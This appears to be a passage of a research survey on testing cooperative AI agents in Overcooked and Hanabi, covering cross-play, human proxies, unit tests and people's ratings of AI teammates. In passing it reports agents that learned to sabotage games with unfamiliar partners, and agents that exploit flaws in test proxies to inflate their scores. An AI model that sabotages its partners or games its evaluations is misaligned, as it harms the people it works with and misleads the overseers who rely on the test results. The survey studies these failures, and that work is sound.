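The total-reward agents did best with each other and worst with a greedy partner. This is a reason for caution about agents trained in Overcooked and Hanabi, where a partner never profits from the agent's loss, so training gives them no reason to guard against one who does. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, similarly criticize ad hoc teamwork for assuming that everyone is cooperating. They add that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from an unskilled partner. In a kitchen, for example, either might block the corridor, and an agent that has learned to be patient with beginners will also tolerate deliberate sabotage.

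Fujimoto and colleagues suggest inferring a partner's type from its actions and including adversaries in training. But the designer must decide which adversaries to include and how often. If there are too many, the agent will presumably tend to mistake clumsy people for adversaries.

Advantage Alignment protects an agent from greedy partners, but it has drawbacks. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which lowers the average result when agents trained this way play each other. The successful agents also exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need them. All of these results come from one family of models, and three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down during training. Telling a model to play tit-for-tat is simpler, but it worked only in the prisoner's dilemma.

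Reciprocity is also fragile when players make mistakes, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) notes this weakness in tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Forgiving some defections breaks the cycle, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. Suppose a player forgives each defection with probability g. In a long game, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 in one round and 3g on average in the next. This beats steady cooperation if (5 + 3g)/2 > 3, which means g > 1/3, so the player can safely forgive up to one defection in three.

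An agent can defend itself against an extortioner by refusing to cooperate, but it loses about 0.91 points a round while it does. If ten rounds of refusal persuade the extortioner to play fairly, the agent gains about 1.09 points in every later round and is ahead after nine more. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues that "unbending" strategies can encourage fairness in this way. However, refusing benefits the agent only if the extortioner can change. Press and Dyson's extortioner is fixed, so an agent that trains only with such partners has no reason to learn to refuse.

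## How far can the tests be trusted?

Melting Pot's main score doesn't count how well an agent's partners do. Common-payoff games avoid this problem because all players receive the same payoff, but the score still depends on the test partners and the situations that come up. A good result with one kind of partner may not carry over to another.

### Three kinds of test partner

| Test partner | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
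|---|---|---|
| Agents from other training runs (cross-play) | The agent doesn't depend on the conventions of its own run | Whether people share the conventions these agents have in common |
| Human proxy | The agent can work with the recorded way of playing | How it would do with people who play differently or get used to it |
| People | The agent works with these people on this task | Rare situations, other groups of people and longer use |

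Cross-play is easy to run and needs no human data, but a low score can have several causes. The agents may follow conflicting conventions, or one may have reached a situation that never came up in its training. If their training rewarded incompatibility, they may also have learned to recognise unfamiliar partners and sabotage the game, as Sarkar and colleagues found.

Tests with people come closest to measuring what designers want to know, but the results are noisy. Suppose scores vary from player to player with a standard deviation of 40 points, and one agent's true average is 10 points higher than another's. If each person plays with only one agent, a study needs about 250 people per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that they learned little from preliminary games with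 people because the results were noisy.

Small studies also miss rare failures. If an agent freezes in one game in 200, there is a 74% chance that it won't freeze at all in a study of 60 games. In a product that plays 10,000 games a day, it would freeze about 50 times daily.

### Why a proxy shares the training partner's blind spots

Carroll and colleagues kept a second clone as a human proxy. Testing an agent with it can show that the agent has merely learned the first clone's quirks, but it can't reveal flaws that both clones have.

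The clones may share flaws partly because they learn from so few games, at most 17 per kitchen for both clones together. Suppose one person in twenty leaves spare dishes on the counters. In 14 games between 28 different people, there is a 24% chance that nobody does this. Neither clone will then have learned the habit, so the agent won't meet it in training and the test won't reveal the gap.

The two clones also shared hand-picked features, a rule for getting unstuck and the researchers' choice of which games to discard. An agent that learns to exploit a flaw caused by one of these choices will probably exploit it in the proxy too, raising its test score. Hanabi records have a similar gap because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, as Bard and colleagues noticed.

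A clone trained on recordings of people resembles them only in situations like the recorded ones. Knott and colleagues note that its errors build up outside those situations. A simulated user's errors build up in much the same way.

A proxy also can't learn an agent's habits over several games. Proxies with a memory are less rigid than Carroll and colleagues' clones, since an unexpected hint in Hanabi can change how they interpret later ones, but their memory resets before each game. A person who has misread the same strange hint in three games may understand it in the fourth, whereas a frozen proxy is as likely to misread it in the thousandth game as in the first. Tests with proxies will therefore tend to underestimate how well people could play with an agent whose habits are odd but easy to learn.

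### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

A gap between self-play and cross-play scores is not always a sign of clashing conventions, though researchers often take it as one. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues show this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which turns on a numbered light. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which pet she saw from whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need a convention.

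Bobs trained by self-play still failed with unfamiliar Alices, because each Bob had learned about only some of the lights. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

The researchers then looked for the same problem in the five original Overcooked kitchens. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play in which practice games started from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together. The table gives average scores.

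| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, added starts | Cross-play, added starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens there was no gap to explain. The added starts closed almost all of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring it fell only from 118 to 71, although cross-play scores doubled. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations in training largely explains the failures, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Coordination Ring supports this less strongly than Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit do. Agents can travel around the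 ring in either direction, which is an obvious source of clashing conventions.

The added starts came from games between the same agents that later met in the test. The experiment is therefore useful for diagnosing the problem, but it doesn't show that the method would prepare an agent for true strangers. Training from the same pool of situations may also have led the agents to develop similar habits.

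OvercookedV2, the new version of the game, makes players depend on each other for information. They see only nearby squares, the recipe changes, and a sign showing the current recipe may be visible to only one of them. Delivering the wrong soup can cost points. The new kitchens come in three types:

- In "grounded coordination" kitchens, the player who sees the recipe can pay to press a button that reveals it to the other.
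- In "test-time protocol" kitchens there is no such button, so the pair has to work out a signal during the game from which deliveries succeed.
- In "demo cook" kitchens, one player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

The next table gives cross-play scores in the simpler kitchen of each type. The last column comes from Chirra and colleagues, whose coding agents wrote programs to play the game.

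| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play, added starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Test-time protocol | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
| Demo cook | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 196 |

Adding starts helps in the new kitchens, but it no longer comes close to closing the gap, so these kitchens test more than whether an agent is familiar with the situations. Fictitious co-play might have done better with more training partners, because its population was fairly small.

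In 2025 none of the methods solved these kitchens. By November 2026, programs from each of the four main models that Chirra and colleagues tested beat every earlier method in the table in all six kitchens. The models' training data might have included descriptions of the kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them and its programs still beat the earlier methods. Programs from separate runs also worked together in two kitchens that the researchers designed themselves. The researchers did not test these programs with human partners.

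### Two stand-ins for Hanabi players

Results are hard to compare when researchers each build their own human proxies. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević and colleagues offer a common test in Hanabi, with two proxies each for the two-player and three-player games. They keep the proxies on their own server. Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies.

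The researchers tested the proxies on unseen human games to check that they still resembled people after their self-play stage. In the two-player game, the proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, and their top four choices included it 95% of the time. The proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. But these checks used recorded moves and games between copies of a proxy, so they don't show whether the proxies react as people would to an unfamiliar AI.

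The table gives average scores with the proxies. Prediction error measures how badly each agent predicts people's moves in the two-player game, so lower is better.

| Agent | Two players | Three players | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
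| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

The plain clone predicted people best but scored worst. The methods ranked differently when a third player joined. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games, so its scores are less certain than the others'.

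All the human games came from one website, hanab.live, where players follow the H-group conventions. In the released two-player games, the average score was 23.4 and the lowest was 13, whereas the average on another site, BoardGameArena, was just under 16. Proxies built from the two sites' games would presumably play very differently, even though both would be based on human play.

Test results can differ even between two stand-ins for players who use the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with the challenge's proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that Hanabi players wrote to follow H-group conventions.

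| Agent | Cross-play | With the proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large bonus for varied actions | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, told the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agent with the best cross-play score did worst with both stand-ins. Off-belief learning and the Fable programs did equally well with the proxies, but differed by almost ten points with Will-Hanabi. This may be partly because the proxies learned from players who mix and adapt the conventions, while Will-Hanabi follows a basic set. The last agent, trained by self-play with a bonus for matching the moves of a program that used the conventions, did best with both. A method that does well with two such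 different partners is a safer choice than one that does well with only one of them.

### Testing one situation at a time

Knott and colleagues borrow the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific awkward inputs. They put an agent in an Overcooked situation where the right move is obvious and check whether the agent makes that move. In one test, a cooked soup is on the counter and the agent should deliver it. In another, the partner carries a soup through a gap without giving way, so the agent should step aside. In a third, the partner stands still, as if away from the keyboard, and the agent has to detect this and take over the work.

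No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner passed 86% of the tests of unusual situations and 95% of the tests of unusual partners. It also passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, although it had almost none, so some of those tests were evidently easier than intended.

The unit test results sometimes contradicted the average score. Knott and colleagues started some agents' practice games from situations in human games, much as OvercookedV2 later did with situations from cross-play. These agents passed more unit tests, but their average score with held-out partners stayed the same or fell.

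A designer can add a test whenever someone finds a new failure, but a perfect result would show only that the agent handles the situations people thought to test.

### Choosing a wider range of test partners

Another approach is to build test partners that cover more of what people might do. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives each test partner private preferences, much as hidden-utility self-play does for training partners. It also keeps the official reward, to discourage sabotage. It then trains a best response to each partner and selects the partners whose best responses differ most, so that the test requires a range of skills.

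Instead of comparing raw scores, they calculate

proximity = J(π, ρ) / J(BR(ρ), ρ)

where π is the agent and ρ the test partner. Suppose a partner that only fetches onions can earn at most 100 points with anyone, and the agent earns 80 with it. With an expert that could earn 240, the agent earns 120. The raw scores suggest the agent works better with the expert, but its proximity is 0.8 with the onion-fetcher and only 0.5 with the expert. Using this measure, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods did worse with skilled partners than with moderate ones.

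They also ranked five training methods by how well the agents did with people, and compared this ranking with the rankings from other tests. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This is encouraging, but five methods in two kitchens are a small sample, and plain self-play came last in every ranking. The test may also favour hidden-utility self-play, because that method creates its training partners in nearly the same way as the test creates its own. Chirra and colleagues object more generally that variety alone doesn't make test partners representative of those an agent will meet.

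### Good scores from partners people dislike

All these tests measure points, but people care about more than points. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an agent trained by other-play and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The players didn't know which was which. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the other-play agent unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

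A larger study shows that learning itself wasn't the problem. Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people play four games with each of two agents from a set of eight (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, while other-play again did at best about as well as SmartBot.

The researchers then checked which measurements predicted the ratings. When they left out an agent that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with unrelated AI agents did not significantly predict its rating (p = 0.34). The two agents that did best on that measure, one of them trained by other-play, got low ratings from people.

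Obviously bad moves seem to have mattered more. Players could click a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they clicked after the agent played a card, the agent had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. The two agents with low ratings made this mistake relatively often. However, the comparison covers only seven agents, excluding the random one, so it can't establish which of their many differences people disliked.

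In Overcooked studies, people have similarly scored more with one agent but found another less frustrating. A designer who trains an agent only to score points has no reason to expect it to be pleasant to work with.

### What short games leave out

Most human studies end before people have had much time to learn what an agent is like. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, online participants played one game of 200 time steps with each agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, includes a Hanabi study in which 94 people played two games with each partner. The paper contrasts this setup with long-term partnerships in which the tasks vary.

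In Siu and colleagues' first study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, even though the agent had changed, so people were apparently still learning. Hu and colleagues note that many advanced Hanabi players mostly play with people they know, so that they can discuss a game afterwards and improve their strategies. A study of two or three games can't show whether an agent that seems odd in the first game would become a valued partner after fifty, or whether its small faults would become intolerable.

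The goals in these studies are also unusually clear. Both players know what earns points, and Siu and colleagues' 2025 study paid people a dollar for each point of their average score. Outside the laboratory, a person may not have decided what they want, or may want something the agent can't see. Knott and colleagues left out cases where the right action depended on the partner's preferences, because their tests needed a single correct answer. For example, if the partner in one test had been holding nothing, fetching either an onion or a dish could have been right.

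Finally, mistakes in these games have almost no consequences. Siu and colleagues (2021) use a definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Hanabi players are uncertain about their cards, but they are hardly vulnerable, since a wrong guess costs them a few dollars at most. Someone who follows a strange hint in a card game might not get into a self-driving car that behaves just as strangely.
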